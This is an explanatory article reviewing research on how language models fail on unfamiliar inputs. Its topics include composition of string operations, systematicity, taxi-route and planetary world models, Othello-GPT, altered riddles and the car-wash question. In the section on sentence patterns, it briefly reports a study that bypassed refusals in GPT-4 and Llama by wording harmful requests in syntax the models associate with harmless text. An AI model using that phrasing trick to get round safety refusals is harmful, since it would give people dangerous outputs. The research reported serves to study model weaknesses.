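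Correct answers can also mislead, because a model may reach them through the wrong steps. Rotating and shifting give the same result in either order. A model trained on one order and tested on the other got every answer right and every intermediate step wrong, because it still applied the operations in the order used in training. When Zhao and colleagues paired the shift with an operation that reverses the string, so that the order mattered, accuracy fell to zero for both the steps and the answers.

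Changes in length had a similar effect. A model trained on four-letter strings solved every four-letter problem and none with two, three, five or six letters. Performance improved when the researchers packed the training text in a way that exposed the model to a range of lengths, so the failure came at least partly from training on strings of a single length. The researchers also changed the format of the questions by inserting, deleting or replacing symbols. Accuracy fell steadily as they changed more symbols. Changes to the letters and operations lowered accuracy more than changes to the rest of the prompt.

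These errors were systematic. The researchers ran most tests at a temperature close to zero and found the same pattern at temperatures up to 1.

### What the generalization bound proves

Zhao and colleagues also give a theorem that limits how badly a model can do on new data:

R(test) ≤ R(train) + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

R(test) is the expected error on the test problems, R(train) is the average error on n training examples, and B is the largest possible error on one problem. Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of problems. It runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Strictly, the last term is valid only for a model chosen without looking at those n examples, whereas a trained model has been fitted to them.

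Suppose an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, so B = 1. The model made no errors on a million training examples. A tenth of the test problems are of a kind that never occurred in training, and the rest are like the training examples, so Δ = 0.1. For δ = 0.05 the last term is about 0.001, so the error rate on the test should be at most about 20 per cent.

If every test problem uses a combination missing from the training data, as in the last three rows of the table, then Δ = 1 and the theorem's upper bound on the error rate is at least 2. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the theorem is consistent with any result from a perfect score to complete failure. It also doesn't explain why one unseen combination should be harder than another. The evidence that accuracy collapses comes from the experiments.

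### A few new examples

Zhao and colleagues easily repaired these failures by fine-tuning a model on data that included the missing combination. About 15 such examples in 100,000 were enough for the model to learn the combination quickly. The researchers call this fine-tuning a patch because it slightly widens the range of familiar problems without giving the model a general ability to reason.

The same result supports a more favourable reading. If so few examples are enough for a whole class of strings, the model cannot be memorizing strings one by one. It had probably learned most of what it needed already, and only had to learn to combine the two operations in that order. But users cannot count on fixing failures by adding examples, since they rarely know in advance which combination a model has never seen.

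### The dispute over combining known parts

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic. Anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John", and they held that neural networks don't explain why these abilities occur together. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni claimed in *Nature* to have answered this challenge with a standard transformer and a special kind of training.

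Each of Lake and Baroni's training problems contains a small invented language. "Fep" might stand for a disc of some colour and "blicket" for "repeat the previous disc three times". The words change meaning from problem to problem, so the network has to work out the meanings from the examples in its input. In the test, the examples show one colour word only on its own, and the question combines it with the words for operations. Lake and Baroni also gave the task to people, and reported that one version of their network was perfectly systematic.

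Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested that same version on 100 random questions built from Lake and Baroni's own rules. They tried each question with every assignment of words to colours, which should make no difference to a system that applies a rule. The network got 51 questions right under all the assignments, 24 under some and 25 under none. On one question, its accuracy was 62 per cent when green was the colour it had seen only on its own, and 16 per cent when yellow was.

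Operations in the training data had produced between two and eight discs. The network could not learn to repeat a disc nine times or once, even though repeating it once only requires leaving it as it is. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks without rules that output four discs, those networks could not reliably handle four, although their training data included three and five.

Lake and Baroni gave people only a few of the more complex questions, and nobody has tested people on the new ones. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better. That is plausible for repeating something once or four times, but less certain for long strings of nested operations. The two sides also disagree about what would settle the matter. Lake and Baroni compare behaviour, but Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why a mind with one of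 these abilities must have the other, and even a perfect score would not provide one.

The network's behaviour matters more for explaining why models fail on unfamiliar input. It answered 51 questions correctly under every assignment, which is far better than the 0.01 per cent on double shifts, and it could not have done this by memorizing word meanings. Training on many small languages seems to have taught the network to combine parts, but only within the range of its training problems.

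### Sentence patterns tied to topics

Training data can also tie an answer to the grammar of a question. Zewe, in *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, describes experiments that Chantal Shaib, Vinith Suriyakumar and colleagues published as *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025). The researchers planted a spurious correlation by building training data in which each topic came with only one sentence pattern, meaning one order of parts of speech. Questions about countries, for example, might all have the form of "Where is Paris located?" The pattern therefore predicted the topic perfectly.

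Next, the researchers kept the grammar but replaced the words with synonyms, antonyms or random words. The models often still gave the original answer, even when the question had become nonsense. Zewe gives the example "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", to which a model might answer "France". When the researchers instead kept the meaning and changed the grammar, the models often failed on questions they had answered correctly before.

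The second result is more serious because a model should still answer correctly when a clear question is put in a different word order. The first is easier to defend, since someone who types a garbled question about Paris may well want to know where it is, so "France" could be a reasonable guess. Together, the two tests show that the answers depended on word order, which should not have mattered, and too little on meaning.

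The researchers found the same behaviour in GPT-4 and Llama, where it significantly lowered performance. They also got models to answer harmful requests that the models would normally refuse, by phrasing the requests in a pattern the models associated with harmless text. They had not yet studied reasoning models.

### Taxi routes and the map behind them

A model could learn more than patterns. The most efficient way to predict routes through a city, for example, might be to learn the street map. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers do this, using a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each model was given a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, and learned to predict the next turn. One model trained on shortest routes, a second on shortest routes with random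 variations in street length, and a third on random walks.

All three models did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100 per cent of their next turns were legal, and 97 per cent of the first model's routes between pairs of places that had not occurred together in training were the shortest possible.

But legal moves are weak evidence that a model has a map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all are full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, although it has no information about the board. They therefore tested the models on pairs of different routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a model with a correct map should accept the same ones for each. On a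 scale where 1 is perfect, the shortest-route model scored 0.10, the second model 0.05 and the random-walk model 0.50.

The researchers also reconstructed a map from the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others. To check whether occasional errors in the routes could cause this, they added errors to routes from the real map at the model's error rate. The map they reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

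The problem led to invalid routes when the models had to take detours. Without detours, 99 per cent of the shortest-route model's routes were valid. When the researchers gave each turn a 1 per cent chance of being replaced by a random legal one, the figure fell to 69 per cent. The random-walk model did much better, with 74 per cent of its routes valid even when the chance was 75 per cent. A forced turn is an intervention, and Richens and Everitt's theorem gives reason to expect that a system without the right model of its surroundings will fail under some interventions.

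Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, have since shown that a bad reconstructed map does not prove that the internal map is bad. They examined the random-walk model's internal activity and found a distinct code for each intersection. For 99.6 per cent of the intersections, they could detect from this activity at least 90 per cent of the time that the taxi was there. They also changed the code during a ride so that it stood for a different intersection, one move from the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the model made the move that would have been right from the false position. It never made that move without the change, so the model uses its internal map to choose its turns.

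The model's errors came from losing track of the taxi's position. Its codes for thousands of intersections overlap, and when the signal for the true position weakens, the code for another intersection can dominate. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but impossible where the taxi is. This happened mainly after many moves with the destination still far away, a situation that made up 0.1 per cent of training positions and 5.4 per cent of test positions. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the signal for the true position, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the score for accepting the same continuations rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

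Much of this model's failure therefore came from applying a good map badly rather than from lacking one. In the other two models, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections (the shortest-route model) and 17.1 per cent (the one trained on varied shortest routes). Vafa and colleagues' conclusion still seems right for those two, although both models found excellent routes.

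### Good orbits, wrong forces

Kepler described how planets move, and Newton later explained the motion with a law of gravity that also applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn such a law. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

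They then trained the model a little further to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, that force is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The predicted forces were poor. The researchers used a program to search for a formula that fitted the predictions, and they repeated this for five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and three of the five left out distance altogether. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

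The comparison is not quite fair, because the transformer had to infer the masses from the planets' positions, and a light planet's mass hardly affects its own path. Some of the error may therefore reflect missing information. The strange formulas are also best read as fits to erratic predictions, not as laws the model had learned. But neither point explains why distance had so little influence, since the positions were in the input.

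The way those positions were encoded may partly explain this result. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the encoding did not show which bins were close together in space. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that transformers can learn the correct physics if their design favours smoothness in space, continuity in time and reliance on recent positions. None of these assumptions contains the law of gravity. A model can therefore learn the underlying law by learning to predict a sequence, but accurate predictions do not guarantee that it has done so.

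### Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence that sequence prediction can produce a world model comes from Othello, a game played on a 64-square board. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained transformers on lists of moves, without giving them the rules or a picture of the board. The resulting models, known as Othello-GPT, nearly always predicted legal moves, and the researchers could read the state of the board from the models' internal activity.

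In 2024, Vafa and colleagues applied their stricter tests to the two versions of Othello-GPT, and only the one trained on artificially generated games did well. It recognised when different openings led to the same board, and it kept producing nearly perfect games after forced moves. The version trained on championship games did badly on the first test and failed immediately on the second. Expert players, like drivers who take the shortest route, avoid most possible situations, so their records contain little about what happens in them.

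In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained further Othello models and then asked them to reproduce the board. The reproduced boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. These models had learned enough about the board to predict the next move, but not enough for other tasks that depend on it, such as working out who has more pieces. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar codes. That model also had an accurate map, and the grouping limited the damage from errors, because a turn that is legal at the mistaken intersection is often legal at the real one too.

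### Whether small models can stand for large ones

Small models with narrow training may fail for reasons that do not apply to a large commercial one. Training only on pairs of operations on four-letter strings gives a model little evidence that length can vary, whereas a large part of the internet includes many procedures carried out on inputs of many different lengths. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their letter strings lack the richness of natural language and that nobody outside the company that trained a commercial model can measure how far a question lies from its training data.

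The researchers tested whether model size mattered. Models trained from scratch showed the same pattern at sizes from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. The researchers also fine-tuned two existing language models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 14 billion. On new combinations of familiar operations, Llama 3 scored 8.52 per cent and Qwen3 scored 0.01 per cent. After training on two-step problems, both models solved all two-step problems but almost none with one or three steps.

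This is weaker evidence about large models than it looks. The fine-tuning used about three million examples in a single rigid format, which may itself have made the models rigid. A better test would be to explain the two operations in the prompt, without any fine-tuning, and ask the model for a new combination.

Size alone doesn't explain the taxi results either. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers greatly improved performance on the taxi task, while making the layers wider had a negligible effect. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, a deep but narrow model completed 96.7 per cent of its rides without an illegal move, compared with 91.5 per cent for a much larger model with the same number of layers.

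The training data seems to matter more. In the taxi experiment, training on random walks led to a better map than training on shortest routes. Similarly, training on artificial Othello games led to a better model of the board than training on expert games. These results support Gwern's argument that sufficiently varied text pushes a network towards general rules. However, the random-walk data was also about 40 times as large as the shortest-route data, which may explain some of the difference in the taxi experiment.

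Large models have shown some of the same inconsistency. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other. It scored 0.21 out of 1 on this test, so its perfect score on the puzzles did not depend on a consistent record of which seats were still possible. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results cannot show whether later reasoning models keep such a record.

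## Experiments with familiar puzzles that have been altered

A puzzle that appears on many websites is almost certainly in a commercial model's training data. Researchers take such a puzzle, alter one fact so that the answer changes or becomes obvious, and see whether the model still gives the old answer. Others have altered medical questions in the same way.

In one well-known puzzle, 100 people walk past a row of 100 closed lockers. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, and the third changes every third one, opening it if it is shut and shutting it if it is open. The rest continue in the same way, leaving 10 lockers open. In the altered version, only the first two people walk past, so every second locker stays open and the answer is 50. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) report that Google's Gemini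 answered 10 to both versions. A counting mistake might give 49 or 51, but 10 almost certainly comes from the original puzzle. The altered version is much easier, so difficulty cannot explain why a model fails only on that one.

### Early versions of the test

Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues used a related design in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They took familiar tasks and changed one convention in each, for example by asking for sums in base 9, where 7 + 5 is 13. They checked separately whether the models understood the new convention. The models usually did better than chance under the new rules, but clearly worse than under the usual ones.

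*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) tested models on a simple question and changed only the numbers. In one version, Alice has four sisters and one brother, and the model must say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is five, because Alice is also his sister. GPT-4 almost never got this right, but it was nearly always right when Alice had one sister and four brothers. The usual wrong answer was the number of sisters given in the question. The models could say how many girls the family had, which is the same number as the correct answer, so they could count and knew the family terms.

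A later revision of the study included reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-preview answered almost every version correctly, even a harder question about cousins that the smaller o1-mini nearly always got wrong. But on a puzzle about overlapping circles of colleagues, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from under 60 per cent to over 80 per cent, depending on a single number in the puzzle.

The revision also shows how a published test can lose its value. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet a month after the first version of the study appeared. The model answered three of the four original number combinations correctly every time, but did much worse on a similar question about Alice and Bob that was not in the first version. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that Claude had been trained on the original question. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on that question, it showed the same pattern. This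 shows that training on one puzzle can teach a model to solve it without teaching it to solve close variants, though it does not prove that Claude was trained on the question.

### Hard puzzles made trivial

Malek and colleagues collected 97 well-known puzzles and edited each by hand to make the answer obvious, calling the results "unpuzzles". In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to work out whether all the chameleons could end up the same colour.

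The chameleons could not all become the same colour. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. If only one colour remained, the other two counts would both be zero, and so would their difference. Two of the starting counts would therefore have to differ by a multiple of three, but the differences are 2, 2 and 4. The unpuzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and all 47 end up maroon.

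Every model did worse on the trivial versions than on the originals. People also read the solutions and counted those that contained assumptions or steps wrongly carried over from the original puzzle:

| Model | Original puzzles solved | Trivial versions solved | Trivial versions with carried-over material |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 76 of 97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 41 of 97 |
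| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 38 of 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 34 of 97 |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | not counted |

The researchers did not count carried-over material for o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, because it often gave only a final answer. In the most extreme cases, a model reproduced almost the whole original solution and got the answer wrong. This happened in 31 of GPT-4o's solutions, 22 of o1's and 20 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

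Reusing material from the original puzzle did not always lead to a wrong answer. On the chameleon unpuzzle, o1 worked through the old argument about multiples of three and found that it no longer ruled out an island of maroon chameleons. It correctly concluded that this outcome was possible, but the old argument's failure to rule it out did not prove that, and o1 missed the fact that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off. Marking only the final answers would therefore have missed some of this reuse.

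The people who wrote the unpuzzles were told to keep one only if large models still gave the original puzzle's solution or answer. The table therefore shows that the effect exists and was weaker in newer models, but not how often models would fail on altered puzzles in general.

### The same logic in a new setting

A model that fails an unpuzzle might lack the skill to solve even the easy problem, or it might have the skill but follow the old solution because the wording is familiar. To tell these apart, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles with a new setting and the same logic. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and when fans of two teams meet, both switch to the third team. A model that was misled by the familiar wording should do better on the rewritten versions, while one that lacks the skill should still fail.

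All nine models in this comparison did better in the new setting. GPT-4o rose from 33 to 52 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 55 to 66 and o1 from 50 to 59. o3 rose from 75 to 80 per cent, but that is a difference of only about three puzzles and could be due to chance.

This is good evidence that familiar wording caused some of the errors, but it probably did not cause all of them, since GPT-4o still failed almost half the questions in the new setting. It may have lacked the skill to answer some of them. The version with football teams may also have triggered memorized answers because it kept the old puzzle's structure, in which case the control would understate the effect of memorization.

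The way the researchers chose the questions, by contrast, would have widened the gap in scores even if wording made no difference. They selected unpuzzles that were hard for models, but they had language models write the new versions and kept a version only if the model that wrote it could solve it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did not write any of the new versions, also improved, from 55 to 63 per cent. But a question that one model can solve is probably easier for other models too, so this improvement could also come from the selection.

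### Old solutions with false reasons

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and tested 11 models. They report that the best models solved the originals almost perfectly. Of the variants, o3 solved the most, 89 (59.7 per cent), followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 58.4 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 with 54.4 per cent. GPT-4o solved 29.5 per cent.

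In one of the originals, a condemned man must choose between a room full of fire, a room full of armed killers and a room of lions that have not eaten for three years. He should choose the lions, because they must have starved to death. The variant changes the three years to three days. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still chose the lions, and one justified the choice with the false claim that "Lions that haven't eaten in 3 days would be dead".

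A wrong belief about lions could also produce this answer. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues do not report asking the models separately how long a lion can go without food, so the example does not rule that out. But models from three companies made the same choice, and the question closely resembles the famous riddle, so the riddle is the more likely source.

Some of the expected answers are debatable. In the lion variant, the expected answer is the first room because its fire is in a fireplace, although the question says the room is full of raging fires. In another variant, a dog crosses a river without getting its fur wet. The usual answer is that the river was frozen, but the variant is set on a hot, rainy day, and the expected answer is that the dog is bald. This answer is also a trick, so a model could miss it without reciting a memorised answer. The study says that people do much better on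 the variants but gives no human score. The 59.7 per cent is therefore best used to compare o3 with other models, not to measure how often it fails on easy questions.

### Riddles with the trick removed

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest comparison with people. The researchers made 30 pairs of puzzles by taking riddles from the internet and changing a few words to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, three days after he arrived, so there is nothing to explain. In another riddle, two fathers and two sons share three fish and get one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version, there are four fish and four people.

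Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times. The prompt called the questions "word problems" and asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. The researchers also tested 100 adults at Princeton University, who each answered three genuine riddles and three altered ones.

To measure memorization, the researchers gave each model the first 40 per cent of every genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The table shows the results for six of the models, with averages for all nine and for the people:

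| | Riddles recited almost exactly | Genuine riddles answered correctly | Altered riddles answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| All nine models | | 84.9% | 50.7% |
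| People | | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models did better on the genuine riddles and the people did better on the altered ones. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8 per cent came from answering as if there were a trick when there was none, a pattern too consistent to be likely by chance.

The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the genuine version and the less likely it was to solve the altered one. The researchers measured memorization by scoring how closely each model's continuation of a riddle matched the real text. An increase of one standard deviation in this score multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for the genuine riddle and by 0.76 for the altered one. A 50 per cent chance of a correct answer would rise to about 59 per cent in the first case and fall to about 43 per cent in the second. These opposite effects suggest that the models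 were recalling the old answer, which was right only for the genuine version. If the memorized riddles were just easier to understand, the models should have done better on both versions.

But memorizing riddles does not always lead to the error. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each recite 13 of the 30 riddles, yet Gemini got 86.0 per cent of the altered ones right and Claude only 34.6 per cent. The researchers estimate that Gemini used a trick on 97.6 per cent of the genuine riddles and 3.4 per cent of the altered ones, while Claude used one on 97.7 per cent and 77.8 per cent.

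Fascendini and colleagues conclude that people choose how to reason more flexibly than current models do. People adapted to the type of question, looking for a trick in 63.3 per cent of the genuine riddles and 11.6 per cent of the altered ones. But Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted even more and scored higher than they did on both types, so the conclusion does not hold for every model in the study.

The comparison also gave people an advantage. The researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle, so the rest had no old answer to recall. A fairer test would use people who know the riddles by heart. Participants also saw a mixture of original and altered riddles in one sitting, which could have taught them that some questions had no trick. The models saw each question on its own.

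The marking was lenient in places. The cowboy in the test arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday. The researchers still gave credit for the answer that his horse was called Sunday, because it doesn't contradict his leaving on Monday. They also marked the answers by a stricter scheme, and the models again did worse on the altered riddles.

### Correcting a misquotation

If a friend told you the cowboy riddle but said "Monday" at the end, you might assume a slip of the tongue and answer "the horse is called Friday". A model may do something similar, since the famous answer can remain the most probable one after a one-word change, as in the earlier calculation. That answer could then be a sensible reply to what the user probably meant.

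Fascendini and colleagues discuss a related objection, that looking for a trick is a rational bet if questions that look like riddles nearly always have one. They reply that, whatever one calls this, the models did not check whether the question needed a trick. This reply does not rule out the possibility that the models treated the altered riddle as a misquotation. A model could read the riddle correctly, find that it makes no sense to ask how something so ordinary is possible, and decide that the user had misquoted the original.

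In the Phantom Recall study, one model openly replaced an altered puzzle with the original. In the original, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle, and each picks a direction at random and walks along the edge. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in 2 of the 8 possible cases, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they never collide. The model said it was reading this phrase as picking a direction at random, and answered 3/4. That reading was reasonable given the odd phrasing, and the user could correct it because the model had stated it. Two other models made the same substitution without mentioning it.

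Other answers are harder to defend. In the lion riddle, the models accepted that the lions had gone three days without food and claimed that lions would die or become harmless in that time. If the models had thought "three days" was a mistake, they could have said that it must have been three years.

The Linda problem is another example. The original describes a politically active woman and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The right answer is a bank teller, because adding a condition can never make something more likely. The unpuzzle states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the movement. o1 recited the classic problem and its explanation, and wrongly answered "bank teller". It seems unlikely that o1 took the change for a misquotation,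 since people who misquote a puzzle rarely add a whole sentence that gives away the answer.

The most direct way to test whether models are correcting what they take to be a misquoted puzzle is to tell them to take the wording literally. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told models to read the problem twice, not to use memorized solutions and not to assume a standard interpretation. Five small models with publicly available weights improved by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points. The highest-scoring one, a Qwen model, went from 49.7 to 56.4 per cent. If these models had mainly been correcting misquotations, the prompt should have removed most of their errors, but most remained. The result is less informative about large models, which may be better at noticing a possible slip and at following the instruction.

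Moving an unpuzzle to a new setting does not help decide which explanation is right, because both predict a better score. In the version with football fans, there is no famous text for the model to recite or for the user to have misquoted.

The misquotation explanation is most plausible where changing one or two words makes a question seem pointless, as in many of the altered riddles. It cannot explain the wrong answers about Alice's brother, because that question had no famous answer for the model to restore. Even where the explanation applies, a model that answers a different question without saying so gives the user no way to notice the change.

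### Reasoning modes and newer models

Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the nine models used a reasoning mode, but they explicitly switched it off only for Qwen3.5 and left the others on their default settings. If Gemini 3.1 Pro did some hidden reasoning by default, that might have contributed to its high score. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested in the same way, got only 47.0 per cent of the altered riddles right. The models were also asked to explain their answers in one sentence, which left little room for visible working, so the study mainly shows how models perform when they answer quickly.

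Tests of reasoning models suggest that reasoning often helps. In Phantom Recall, o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o got wrong, while GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 got wrong. In the unpuzzles study, o3's score dropped less than any other model's on the full set. On the 64 puzzles used to test a change of setting, it did slightly better on the trivial versions (75 per cent) than on the originals (73 per cent). But o3 and GPT-4o also differ in other ways, so the comparison between them does not show how much of the gain came from reasoning.

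Gemini 2.0 Flash and a related reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, allow a closer comparison. On the same 64 puzzles, they scored 67 and 66 per cent respectively on the original versions. The reasoning model did worse on the trivial versions, with 36 per cent against 53, and in the new setting, with 48 per cent against 70. Extra steps can therefore make an easy question harder, for example if the model uses them to repeat a long solution that the question no longer needs.

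By the first half of 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro already mostly avoided this failure without being explicitly asked to reason. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not, and these results don't show how they would have done with a reasoning mode switched on. An experiment could settle this by giving the same model the same pairs with reasoning on and off, and telling it in half the runs that the wording is deliberate. If that note alone removed the errors, the model had probably been treating the altered wording as a mistake and correcting it.

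## Experiments with everyday questions that hide a requirement

An everyday question can mislead a model by leaving out a requirement so obvious that people rarely state it. Unlike an altered riddle, such a question has no famous original for the model to recite or restore.

### The car-wash question

On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user named Kévin posted a question of this kind. He wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that Kévin put the question to Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and that all four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

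Four days later, Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service, published a larger test, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. He gave 53 models the question with no further instructions, and each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. He asked every model once, then ten more times to see whether its answer was stable.

On the single run, 11 models correctly chose to drive and 42 chose to walk. Over the ten runs, only five models chose to drive every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Another 15 chose to drive at least once, and 33 never did. Some of the correct answers on the single run were therefore lucky. Perplexity's Sonar, for example, chose to drive on that run but to walk on all ten later ones. Its original answer ignored the need to bring the car, and justified driving on the grounds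 that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive.

The survey company Rapidata put the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5 per cent chose to drive. Only seven of the 53 models did better over ten runs. The people only had to press one of two buttons and had no incentive to think hard, so some of those who didn't choose to drive may have answered carelessly.

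### The causal fact behind the answer

Walking and driving both take the person to the car wash, but only driving takes the car. If you make the person walk, the car stays at home, whether the distance is 50 metres or 5 kilometres. Distance affects the time and fuel the trip takes, but not whether walking gets the car washed.

Most short errands don't require a car, so a short distance usually goes with advice to walk, but that correlation is spurious here. Most of the wrong answers in Wunderlich's test gave reasons that suit an ordinary errand: the trip is short, and walking saves fuel and is better for the environment.

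The models may have known that the car has to be at the car wash, even though they answered wrongly. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times, with the distance changed to 100 metres, and it recommended walking every time. When Jo then asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", the model corrected itself in 95 per cent of the runs. The follow-up is a strong hint, but it contains no information about cars or car washes that the model didn't already have. The error therefore most likely comes from a familiar pattern overriding a fact the model already had.

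### How the answer changes with distance

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, examined how the requirement and the distance combine. They used seven models with publicly available weights: five Qwen models, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. This allowed them to calculate the probability of each answer directly instead of estimating it from repeated runs. Their score was

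s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means the model prefers walking. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the models preferred walking in all six wordings the researchers tried, while GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving in all six.

The researchers then tried 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they varied the distance to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near. If the requirement governed the decision, the car-wash score would be negative at every distance, because the car has to get there even from 10 metres away. If the requirement were one influence among several, the car-wash score would fall with distance as the coffee score does, but from a lower starting point.

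The second pattern appeared in all seven models, with a correlation between the two curves of 0.80 to 0.97. For Qwen3-32B, the score for coffee 10 metres away was 8.4, or odds of about 4,400 to 1 in favour of walking. For the car wash at the same distance, it was 4.9, or about 130 to 1. The need to bring the car greatly reduced the odds of walking, but the model still strongly favoured it. Among the distances tested, the model first preferred driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash, although it should have chosen driving to the car wash at every distance.

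GPT-OSS-120B answered the car wash question correctly largely because it had only a weak preference for walking. Even for coffee 10 metres away, the odds in favour of walking were only about 2.5 to 1, so a small shift was enough to make it prefer driving. Li and colleagues conclude that its answers depend on the same two influences as the other models' answers, but with a different balance between them.

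That conclusion is less secure than the one about the other six. A model that understood the requirement could still become more confident about driving as the distance grew, since a long walk is a second reason to drive. A falling curve is clear evidence of a mistake only where it is above zero, and GPT-OSS-120B's car-wash curve never rises above zero. The model did slightly prefer walking to a tyre shop 10 metres away, but the user in that question had a flat tyre, so driving is not an obvious answer. Elsewhere, Li and colleagues list driving on a flat tyre as an example of a plan that cannot work.

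The method also measures only a model's immediate answer. The researchers inserted a marker for the final answer at the start of the response, so the models could not write out their reasoning first.

### Five kinds of hidden requirement

To find out how common such errors are, Li and colleagues built a test of 500 prompts and gave it to 14 models, with ten runs per prompt. In 142 of the prompts, a prominent detail such as a low price or a short distance favours one choice, and an unstated requirement rules it out. The average scores varied with the kind of requirement:

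| What the requirement concerns | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: an object must be at the destination | The car at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedure: a step or opening time matters | The shop is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope: the place must offer the service | Tyre repair at a petrol station | 83.9% |
| Capability: the method must be able to do the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
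| Validity: a precondition must hold | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% |

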